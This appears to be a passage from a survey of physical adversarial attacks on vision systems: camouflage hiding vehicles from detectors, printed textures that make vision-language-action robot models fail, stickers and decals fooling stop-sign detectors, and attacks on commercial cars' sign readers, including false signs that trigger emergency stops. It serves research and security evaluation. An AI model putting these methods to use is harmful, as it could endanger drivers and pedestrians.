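EOT maximises an average, so it can produce a pattern that fails completely from a few directions. Suppose an attacker considers 100 views and compares two patterns. Pattern A gives the chosen label a probability of 0.6 in every view. Pattern B gives it 0.99 in 99 views and 0.001 in the last one. The average log-probability is −0.51 for A and −0.08 for B, so B scores higher under EOT. If B failed in one of only ten views, its average would be −0.70 and A would score higher. The logarithm therefore heavily penalises a pattern that fails often, but a rare failure may not lower the average enough to rule the pattern out.

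Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, blame this averaging for some of the remaining weakness of adversarial camouflage, which covers a whole vehicle in a printed pattern to hide it from detectors. They minimised a different quantity,

τ·log Σ exp(L(c)/τ)

where L(c) is the attacker's loss for one combination of direction, distance and lighting, and a smaller τ gives the worst combinations more weight. With τ = 1, the value they used, and −log P as the loss, pattern A scores 5.1 and pattern B scores 7.0. Lower is better for the attacker, so A now wins.

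Average precision is a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many objects a detector finds and how many of its detections are right. In simulation, the camouflage reduced the mean score over six detectors from 0.613 to 0.068. Without the special attention to bad views, the mean fell to 0.097, so optimising the ordinary average over views accounted for most of the reduction.

Lou and colleagues also printed the camouflage and stuck it on a 1:24 model of an Audi. They photographed the model from all sides at 20 to 50 centimetres, equivalent to about 5 to 12 metres from a real car. The average precision of YOLOv3, the detector they had used to design the pattern, fell from 0.913 to 0.284. The score was 0.185 in normal light and 0.364 in low light. Lighting made a much larger difference for GCAC, an attack from 2025, which reduced the score to 0.235 in normal light but only to 0.815 in low light.

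In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that most earlier camouflage was also much less effective on the sides of a car than on its front, rear and roof, especially with the camera at ground level. They think this happened because the optimisation concentrated the effect in a few compact areas. To counter this, they blanked out random blocks of the texture at each step, so that the attack could not depend on any single area. An attack counted as successful if the detector's confidence in the car dropped below 50%. Without the blanking, the success rate on the detectors used in training fell from 76.8% to 70.0%.

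Attacks on objects usually include a penalty that keeps the texture smooth. The penalty acts on the whole surface at every step, but the attack's own gradient reaches only the side visible to the camera. While the camera faces the left door, the penalty therefore smooths away the pattern already built up on the right one. Liu and colleagues corrected this by updating only the parts visible in the current view. When they left this rule out, the attack's success rate fell to 66.6%.

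On a 1:18 model car, the printed camouflage succeeded 65.7% of the time against the four detectors used in training and 70.6% to 72.8% against two groups of other detectors. These rates are about ten points lower than in simulation, a gap Liu and colleagues attribute mainly to differences between the simulated and real scenes. Both teams used model cars in their physical tests, so neither team's results show how such a pattern would perform on a full-size vehicle in traffic.

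Liu and colleagues consider EOT and realistic rendering a fairly mature answer to changes of view, and regard transfer to unknown detectors as the main remaining obstacle. Results from Lou and colleagues support this view. Their pattern, designed on YOLOv3 alone, lowered the average precision of DINO, a stronger detector, only from 0.899 to 0.742 in simulation. A camouflage that Liu and colleagues trained on two very different detectors lowered the average precision of a version of DINO from 0.807 to 0.166. The comparison is loose because the two teams used different test scenes and possibly different versions of DINO, but it is consistent with what Liu, Chen and colleagues found in 2016 when they made digital images on several networks at once.

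### Flat patches and robots

A texture that covers an object has an advantage over a flat patch when the view changes, because some of it always faces the camera. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Tex3D*, compared the two on vision-language-action models, which control a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. In simulation, a flat patch made the robot fail its task every time under the original conditions, but only 67.4% of the time when the camera angle changed and 63.4% when the object rotated. Their textures made it fail in roughly 81% to 88% of trials across changes in camera angle, rotation and position.

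In a robot task lasting hundreds of frames, an error while the gripper closes on an object can ruin everything that follows, whereas an error at the start may do no harm. Chen and colleagues therefore gave more weight to frames in which the scene was changing quickly. In one example, the grasp had a weight of 0.90 and the beginning 0.20. One model's average failure rate was 88.1% under the attack with this weighting, 82.1% when every frame counted equally, and 24.1% without an attack.

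Chen and colleagues then 3D-printed objects for a real robot arm and ran 100 trials per task. The tasks failed 66.8% to 67.6% of the time with the textured objects, 40.8% to 50.8% with a flat patch, and 49.8% to 56.6% with a flat patch optimised by EOT. EOT made the patch more effective, but not enough to make up for its flatness. The real-world trials varied the position of the objects, while the camera angle changed only in simulation.

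Here too, attacks were weaker when transferred to another model. Textures made for OpenVLA, an open robot model, caused failure in 27.8% to 36.5% of simulated trials on π0.5, a model from a different family, compared with 65.2% to 71.8% for textures made for π0.5 itself. The normal failure rate of π0.5 was 1.2% to 6.0%.

*AdvScene* (2026) points out that EOT is a method for making a patch and does not show how the finished patch behaves as a real camera moves. It proposes testing one fixed patch in computer reconstructions of real scenes. Many earlier physical tests reported a few successful examples, or success rates from videos in which lighting, pose and distance all varied at once.

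Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) ran one of the more controlled tests in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*. Their patches hide a person from YOLOv2, an older detector. Fine patterns lose their effect with distance, so they built each patch from small areas of uniform colour and adjusted the borders during optimisation. They showed the patches on a screen in front of life-sized cardboard figures of celebrities, which kept the pose, position and lighting the same for every patch. The camera stood 2 to 9 metres away and up to 45 degrees to either side.

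The new patches usually worked better than an earlier design, but the effect of every optimised patch tended to shrink with distance, and it varied erratically from one distance to the next. The effect of angle was less regular than expected, and some patches still worked at the most extreme angles. The cardboard figures became harder to detect from further away even without a patch, so success at long range is weaker evidence that a patch worked.

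The patches were less effective at hiding real people, and failed in most cases when volunteers turned, moved sideways or stretched out their arms, although the optimisation had included random rotations, sizes and brightness. Bagley and colleagues also tested the patches in front of a camera on detectors they had not used in the design, but wrote that the results "were not good enough to be reported". In digital tests, the patches had transferred well to two small detectors and less well to larger ones.

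## Road signs, object detectors and commercial cars, 2017 to 2026

In late July 2017, soon after Lu and colleagues had asked for a pattern that works from most viewpoints, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues published an attack on real road signs in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017). A few black and white stickers on a stop sign made a classifier read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in photographs from all 15 positions they tried.

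### A pattern computed from photographs

Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations or RP2, averages over many views, as EOT does, but many of the views are photographs of a real sign. The team took them from different distances and angles and in different light, because simulated changes can miss physical effects. They then added more variation in software by cropping, brightening and shifting the pictures. The attack looks for the pattern δ that will

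minimise λ·‖M·δ‖ + NPS(δ) + E[J(f(x + T(M·δ)), y*)]

E is the average over the pictures x, and J is the loss of the classifier f for the attacker's target label y*. M is a mask that is 1 where a sticker may go and 0 elsewhere, which keeps the pattern off the background. T turns and resizes the pattern to match the sign in each picture, and NPS is the non-printability score from the work on eyeglass frames.

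To decide where to put the stickers, the team ran the attack twice. In the first run, the pattern could cover the whole sign, but a penalty on the total change concentrated it in the areas where it had the most effect. The team then drew a mask over those areas and ran the attack again. They used mask shapes that resemble graffiti because most people are used to graffiti on road signs and ignore it.

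The team built two classifiers and used their weights. One recognizes 17 common types of American road sign with 91% accuracy, and the other recognizes German signs and American stop signs with 95.7% accuracy.

| Change to the sign | Classifier | Chosen label | Still photographs | Video from a car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over a stop sign | American | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti-like stickers on a stop sign | American | Speed limit 45 | 66.7% | – |
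| Abstract stickers on a stop sign | American | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract stickers on a stop sign | German | Speed limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |
| Poster with a faded arrow on a right-turn sign | American | Stop | 73.3% | – |

Each figure for still photographs comes from 15 pictures, taken 1.5 to 12 metres from the sign and up to 60 degrees to the side. The graffiti-like stickers failed in five, all taken within about 3 metres, and worked in all seven taken from further away, so they didn't lose their effect with distance, at least up to 12 metres. But the team tested angles of more than 15 degrees only within 3 metres.

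For the videos, the researchers drove towards the sign from about 76 metres away at up to 20 miles per hour and classified every tenth frame. They counted a frame only if the classifier recognised the clean sign from the same place. The attack would have succeeded even if the classifier had taken a majority vote over each video.

### Finding the sign and naming it

The team cropped every picture to the sign by hand before classifying it, so these classifiers never had to find the sign. In October 2017 Lu and colleagues ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the same pictures and videos without cropping them. Both detectors found every altered stop sign in the published pictures, and in the videos they found the altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues thought the result too obvious to need statistics and gave no rates.

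Their test switched from a classifier to a detector, but also from a network whose weights the attackers had used to one they had never attacked. Some of the failure may therefore have been an ordinary failure of the attack to transfer between networks.

Lu and colleagues nevertheless had good reason to expect a detector to be harder to fool. Cropping tightly to a sign and resizing the crop keeps the sign at the same size and in the same place, which removes most of the effect of distance and much of the effect of angle. A detector has to draw its own box around the sign, and its boxes are inexact. A box is usually scored by dividing the area it shares with the correct box by the total area the two cover, and a common standard accepts 0.5. A box of the right size can be shifted sideways by a third of its width and still pass, since the shared area is then 2/3 of the box's area and the total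 is 4/3. An adversarial pattern therefore has to work at many positions within the box.

A detector can also use the surroundings of the sign, which a tight crop removes. Lu and colleagues added that the classifiers received only 32 by 32 pixels, while each YOLO prediction uses at least 64 by 64, so the attacker would have to change more pixels. This argument is weaker than the others, because a sticker covers the same share of the sign at any resolution.

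In a later version of the sticker paper, Eykholt and colleagues tested part of this objection. They cropped the pictures at random, keeping most of the sign in view, to imitate inexact boxes. The abstract stickers then produced the attacker's chosen label 70% of the time on the American classifier, down from 100%, and 60% of the time on the German one, down from 80%. But the American classifier still mislabeled the sign in 90% of cases, and the German one did so in every case.

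Lu and colleagues also had a theoretical doubt. A pattern that works across two angles and a range of sizes implies that the network's errors follow the geometry of viewing, and they asked how a network could learn such errors. Training on pictures that show objects from many sides might have produced them, but Lu and colleagues found it simpler to suppose that cropping had removed the differences between views. The printed turtle, made public at the end of the same month, favours the explanation they rejected, because it fooled a classifier from most directions and cropping cannot undo the rotation of a solid object.

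They did not claim that detectors were immune, only that nobody had yet shown a physical object that fooled one.

### Detectors fail too

Nearly the same team that made the stickers supplied such an object in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*. Their target, YOLO v2, divides a picture into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and predicts five boxes for each, or 1,805 boxes in all. Each box has a confidence that it contains an object and a probability for each of 80 classes. To hide a stop sign, an attacker has to suppress it in every box, so the team minimised

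J = max P(stop sign in box b), over all boxes b

Once the highest of these probabilities is below the detection threshold, all the others are too. This gave the attack a narrower goal than the one Lu and colleagues had used in July.

The first patterns failed as soon as the sign moved to another part of the picture, because other grid cells then processed it. The team therefore randomly varied the sign's position and rotation during the optimisation. Their early patterns were also pixelated and worked less well from farther away, so they replaced the penalty on the size of the pattern with total variation, which favours smooth patches. The table shows the share of video frames in which each detector missed the altered sign. The team used the weights of YOLO v2 but not those of Faster R-CNN.

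| Pattern | Detector | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | YOLO v2 | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| Stickers | YOLO v2 | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Poster | Faster R-CNN | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Stickers | Faster R-CNN | 58.9% | 18.9% |

The attacks succeeded less often on Faster R-CNN outdoors than the separate effects of moving outdoors and changing detector would suggest. For the stickers, moving outdoors cut success on YOLO to about 75% of its indoor level, and switching to Faster R-CNN indoors cut it to about 69%. If these losses multiplied, the stickers would have worked on Faster R-CNN outdoors in 44% of frames, but they worked in 18.9%. For the poster, the same calculation gives 73%, but the actual rate was 40.2%.

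A pattern probably needs to fool a detector by some margin to keep working in poor light or at a bad angle, and a pattern made for another network has a smaller margin. The poster fooled both detectors equally often indoors, where conditions were stable, so the difference appeared only in harder conditions. Similarly, printing the ballots weakened black-box attacks even more than white-box ones.

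These figures come from a few seconds of video per test, starting 9 metres from the sign, which is too close for a car travelling at 30 miles per hour to stop in time. The paper gives no miss rate for an unaltered sign. The team's version of Faster R-CNN may have missed some unaltered signs too, because it reported only detections with at least 80% confidence.

Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, made a stronger test of Faster R-CNN, this time using its weights. This detector first proposes regions that might contain an object, then classifies each region. Several regions of different shapes usually cover the same sign, so the attacker has to mislead the classification in all of them. Chen and colleagues averaged the loss over the m proposed regions and applied EOT to the result:

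minimise E[(1/m)·Σ L(rᵢ, y*)] + c·‖x′ − x‖²

where L(rᵢ, y*) is the loss for region i and the chosen label, x′ is the altered sign and x the original. The average E covers random backgrounds, positions, sizes and rotations. The detector also discards overlapping regions, a step with no usable gradient. At each round the researchers ran this step normally and then treated the surviving regions as fixed. They changed only the red part of the sign, so that people could still read the white letters.

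They put a real stop sign next to each altered one in a car park and drove towards the pair from about 60 metres away, at 5 to 15 miles per hour. Faster R-CNN found the real sign in every frame of all three videos. It recognised the altered signs in 1 of 1,217 frames, and in 859 it detected nothing where the altered sign stood. It labelled one altered sign "person", as intended, in 47% of its frames and another "sports ball", also as intended, in 36%.

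Those videos answer the 2017 objection for an attacker who has the detector's weights. The camera was moving, the pictures were uncropped, and the detector could recognise an ordinary stop sign from the same distance. The attack was weaker from the side. In indoor photographs taken at 60 degrees, the detector recognised all three signs, because the optimisation had not included such angles. When Chen and colleagues made the patterns less conspicuous, the success rate for the "person" sign fell from 87% to 13%.

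The patterns also transferred badly to other detectors. The researchers ran seven of them on 15 photographs of each sign, or 105 tests per sign. The detectors still recognised the "person" sign in 60 tests, the "sports ball" sign in 75, and the untargeted sign, designed to produce any error at all, in 102. With classifiers, by contrast, untargeted images transferred best. The "sports ball" pattern looks rather like a ball painted on the sign, which may have led other detectors to identify one too.

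### What would an ordinary sticker have done?

If the detector recognises a real stop sign next to the altered one, it could recognise a stop sign from that position. This doesn't show that the adversarial pattern caused the failure, because any large sticker covers part of the sign and might have the same effect. To separate the effect of the pattern from that of covering the sign, researchers need a control sticker with an ordinary design, the same size and in the same place.

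Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, used such controls throughout. They designed a decal two metres wide that hides a vehicle from a camera overhead, using only colours that they had measured from their own printer. In simulated aerial pictures, they placed either the adversarial decal or the unoptimised design it was based on, at the same size, on the same vehicles. They then subtracted one failure rate from the other:

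net success = failures with the adversarial decal − failures with the ordinary decal

They counted only vehicles that the model could find without a decal. The table gives the results for four detectors.

| Detector | Adversarial decal | Ordinary decal | Ordinary as a share of adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 5.1% | 3.4% | 67% |
| Faster R-CNN | 2.9% | 1.1% | 38% |
| FCOS | 5.3% | 4.9% | 92% |
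| YOLOv8n | 4.1% | 3.7% | 90% |

Almost any decal of that size would have worked against FCOS and YOLOv8n. The paper attributes between half and nine tenths of the effect to the mere presence of an object, although its own figures for Faster R-CNN give a little over a third. The researchers used RetinaNet's weights to design the decal, so the weak result against that model isn't a failure to transfer.

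The ordinary decal accounts for less of the effect on some models. DeepLabv3, which labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes, failed on 76.8% of vehicles with the adversarial decal and 17.3% with the ordinary one, so most of the effect came from the adversarial pattern. A grey square on a box truck with a plain roof even improved one model's outline of the vehicle in 96% of pictures.

Shrestha and colleagues also found that the decal did little more than cover things up mainly because one design had to work for all vehicles and views. On SegFormer-B0, another model that labels pixels, they optimised a separate patch for each of 24 pictures, without the limits on colour and detail. These patches erased 47.0% of the vehicle's pixels outside the area they covered. A single patch for all vehicles and views, also made without those limits, erased 6.5%, and the printable decal erased 3.0%. An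 attack fitted to one picture can therefore look far more powerful than one that has to work as a real object.

The stop sign experiments of 2017 and 2018 did not test ordinary stickers or posters for comparison. This matters little for attacks that aimed at a chosen label, since random stickers would be very unlikely to make a classifier label a stop sign "speed limit 45" from 15 positions. It matters more for attacks that only had to make a detector miss the sign. Chen and colleagues offer some informal evidence from four photographs of unusual stop signs, with graffiti, stickers, bad weather or a foreign language. Their detector recognised all four, three of them with 99% confidence, but they picked the photographs from the collection that had supplied the detector's training data.

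Small samples are the other weakness of physical tests. Shrestha and colleagues printed their decal, stuck it on two die-cast models and photographed them in 21 poses and lighting conditions within the simulated range of heights. RetinaNet found the vehicle every time. With no successes in n independent trials, the highest success rate that the data leave plausible at the 95% level is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

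For n = 21 this is 13.3%, more than the 12.1% the simulation predicts for views from nearly overhead. The test therefore doesn't show whether printing ruined the attack.

### Thirty attacks on four cars

An attacker targeting a commercial car doesn't have the detector's weights, and the detector is only one part of the car's system. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. The attack used altered speed limit signs and needed no access to the system's internals, but its success on one car is weak evidence that other cars are vulnerable.

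For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, the researchers who had simulated braking cars in 2023 and one new colleague borrowed or rented four cars, all 2023 or 2024 models from popular brands. The paper lists five candidates, including the Tesla Model 3 and the Toyota Camry, but does not identify the four it covers.

The team reproduced three published attacks that hide signs: the RP2 stickers for detectors, SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). They computed each attack on two open detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, for stop signs and for 25 mph signs. Two of the cars show stop signs to the driver and three show speed limits, which gives five functions and 30 combinations of function, attack and detector. They tested each combination in three drives at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car didn't display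 the sign when the driver needed it.

Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed every time and two succeeded every time, for an overall success rate of 6.7%. The average in the original papers' transfer tests was 51.6%. FTE, which had fooled a commercial car in its original paper, failed on all four.

Both successes were against the stop sign display of the same car. RP2 worked when the team computed it on Faster R-CNN but not on YOLO v5, and SIB worked only when computed on YOLO v5. RP2 had transferred 18.9% of the time in the original tests, so the published results would have given an attacker no reason to choose it for this car.

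The team ran each combination only three times, and by the formula above, three failures out of three are compatible with a true success rate of up to 63%. The team thinks more runs would rarely change a result, because each approach gives the car several chances to detect the sign. They also estimate that their findings apply to at least a third of the sign readers sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is generous, because it counts all sales of five brands, although the team tested only one model each from four of them.

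### A car that remembers the sign

The team suspected that the cars' memory was one reason for the failures. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. Object tracking typically keeps a detection for less than three seconds, but these cars kept it until they had passed the sign's position.

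Suppose there are m moments when such a car could store the sign. A hiding attack has to succeed at all of them, and it succeeds at moment i with probability fᵢ. For an attack that makes the car see a sign that isn't there, let aᵢ be the same probability. Then

P(sign stays hidden) = f₁ · f₂ · … · fₘ

P(false sign appears) = 1 − (1 − a₁) · (1 − a₂) · … · (1 − aₘ)

If every probability is 50% and m is 5, the sign stays hidden 3.1% of the time, but the false sign appears 96.9% of the time.

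*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* applies the first formula to the three hiding attacks, using printed stop signs outdoors at distances of up to 30 metres. The table gives the share of frames in which each attack hid the sign and the estimated chance of hiding it throughout the approach.

| Attack | Known detector, frames | Known detector, whole approach | Six other detectors, frames | Six other detectors, whole approach |
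|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Even when the attacker has the detector's weights, an attack with a high average success rate can still fail at some distances. RP2 hid the sign in every frame at 25 to 30 metres but in only 10.0% of frames at 5 to 10 metres. Because the overall score multiplies the rates across distances, one low rate pulls it down. This probably explains why RP2 and FTE score better on the other detectors, where the average can include a few that never recovered the sign.

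The estimates depend heavily on how quickly a car stores a sign. The team knows only that one second is enough, so they averaged over times from 0.05 to 1 second. At 30 miles per hour, a car covers 30 metres in about 2.2 seconds. An attack that works 90% of the time would hide the sign on 79% of approaches if storing takes a second, but on fewer than 1% if it takes 0.05 seconds. The formula also assumes that the attack succeeds or fails independently at each moment. If it instead fools the car either throughout an approach or not at all, it hides the sign on 90% of approaches.

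Memory can't fully explain why the attacks failed on the road. All six attacks failed against the stop sign display of the one car without memory, and the only display that any attack defeated belonged to a car with memory. Poor transfer must account for a good part of the result.

Some driving functions can rely less on memory because the car must keep responding to what is in front of it. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites an attack by Sato and colleagues that used patches on the road surface to make lane-centring systems steer out of the lane before a driver could react. It also argues for testing attacks on complete hardware, because a detector's error rate alone doesn't predict what the vehicle will do.

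### When both limits apply

When the target is a closed product in the physical world, each limit blocks the usual way around the other. Attackers usually make an adversarial example work through a camera by using EOT to average over many views, but EOT needs gradients from the target or from a model that resembles it. Attackers without gradients usually send the target many queries, but each query to a car's sign reader requires putting up a printed sign and driving past it.

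Testing signs on commercial cars is slow. The team needed more than two hours per car to drive past each of 14 signs three times, or about three minutes a drive. An attacker can observe only whether the car displays the sign. When Ilyas and colleagues attacked Inception using only the top label, the median attack took 2.7 million queries, which would take about 15 years at three minutes each. An attacker could presumably work faster by removing the camera unit and testing it indoors.

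Even without following a gradient, an attacker with access to the same model of car could print a dozen signs from published methods, drive past them in an afternoon and keep any that work. On one of the four cars, that approach would have produced two reliable signs, which would probably fool other cars with the same software. The overall rate of 6.7% is therefore a poor measure of the risk to owners of that car. The team reported the problem to the car's manufacturer.

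Creating false signs is a more promising attack than hiding real ones, because the car's memory helps it succeed. The SIB paper proposed a version of its attack for each purpose. The hiding version looked more effective when measured frame by frame. Once the team allowed for memory, the creating version had an estimated success rate of 64.2% on detectors it was not designed for, compared with 12.4% for the hiding version.

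*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* tests an attack called DiffSign on two commercial sign-recognition systems from leading car brands. DiffSign uses an image generator to make pictures that look like logos or graffiti but that a detector recognizes as a particular sign. The researchers designed the pictures using open models, and 97% of the attacks on the commercial systems succeeded, across two types of sign and several positions. In a driving simulation, the false stop signs caused an unnecessary emergency stop every time, while earlier attacks never did.

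Someone who wants to stop a car could also put up an ordinary copy of a stop sign, which needs no machine learning and should work on every model. The DiffSign researchers reply that a logo breaks no traffic law, arouses less suspicion, and can go on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van. This advantage depends on people not mistaking the picture for a road sign. In their study, 68% of participants took pictures from an earlier attack, which also used an image generator, for real traffic signs.
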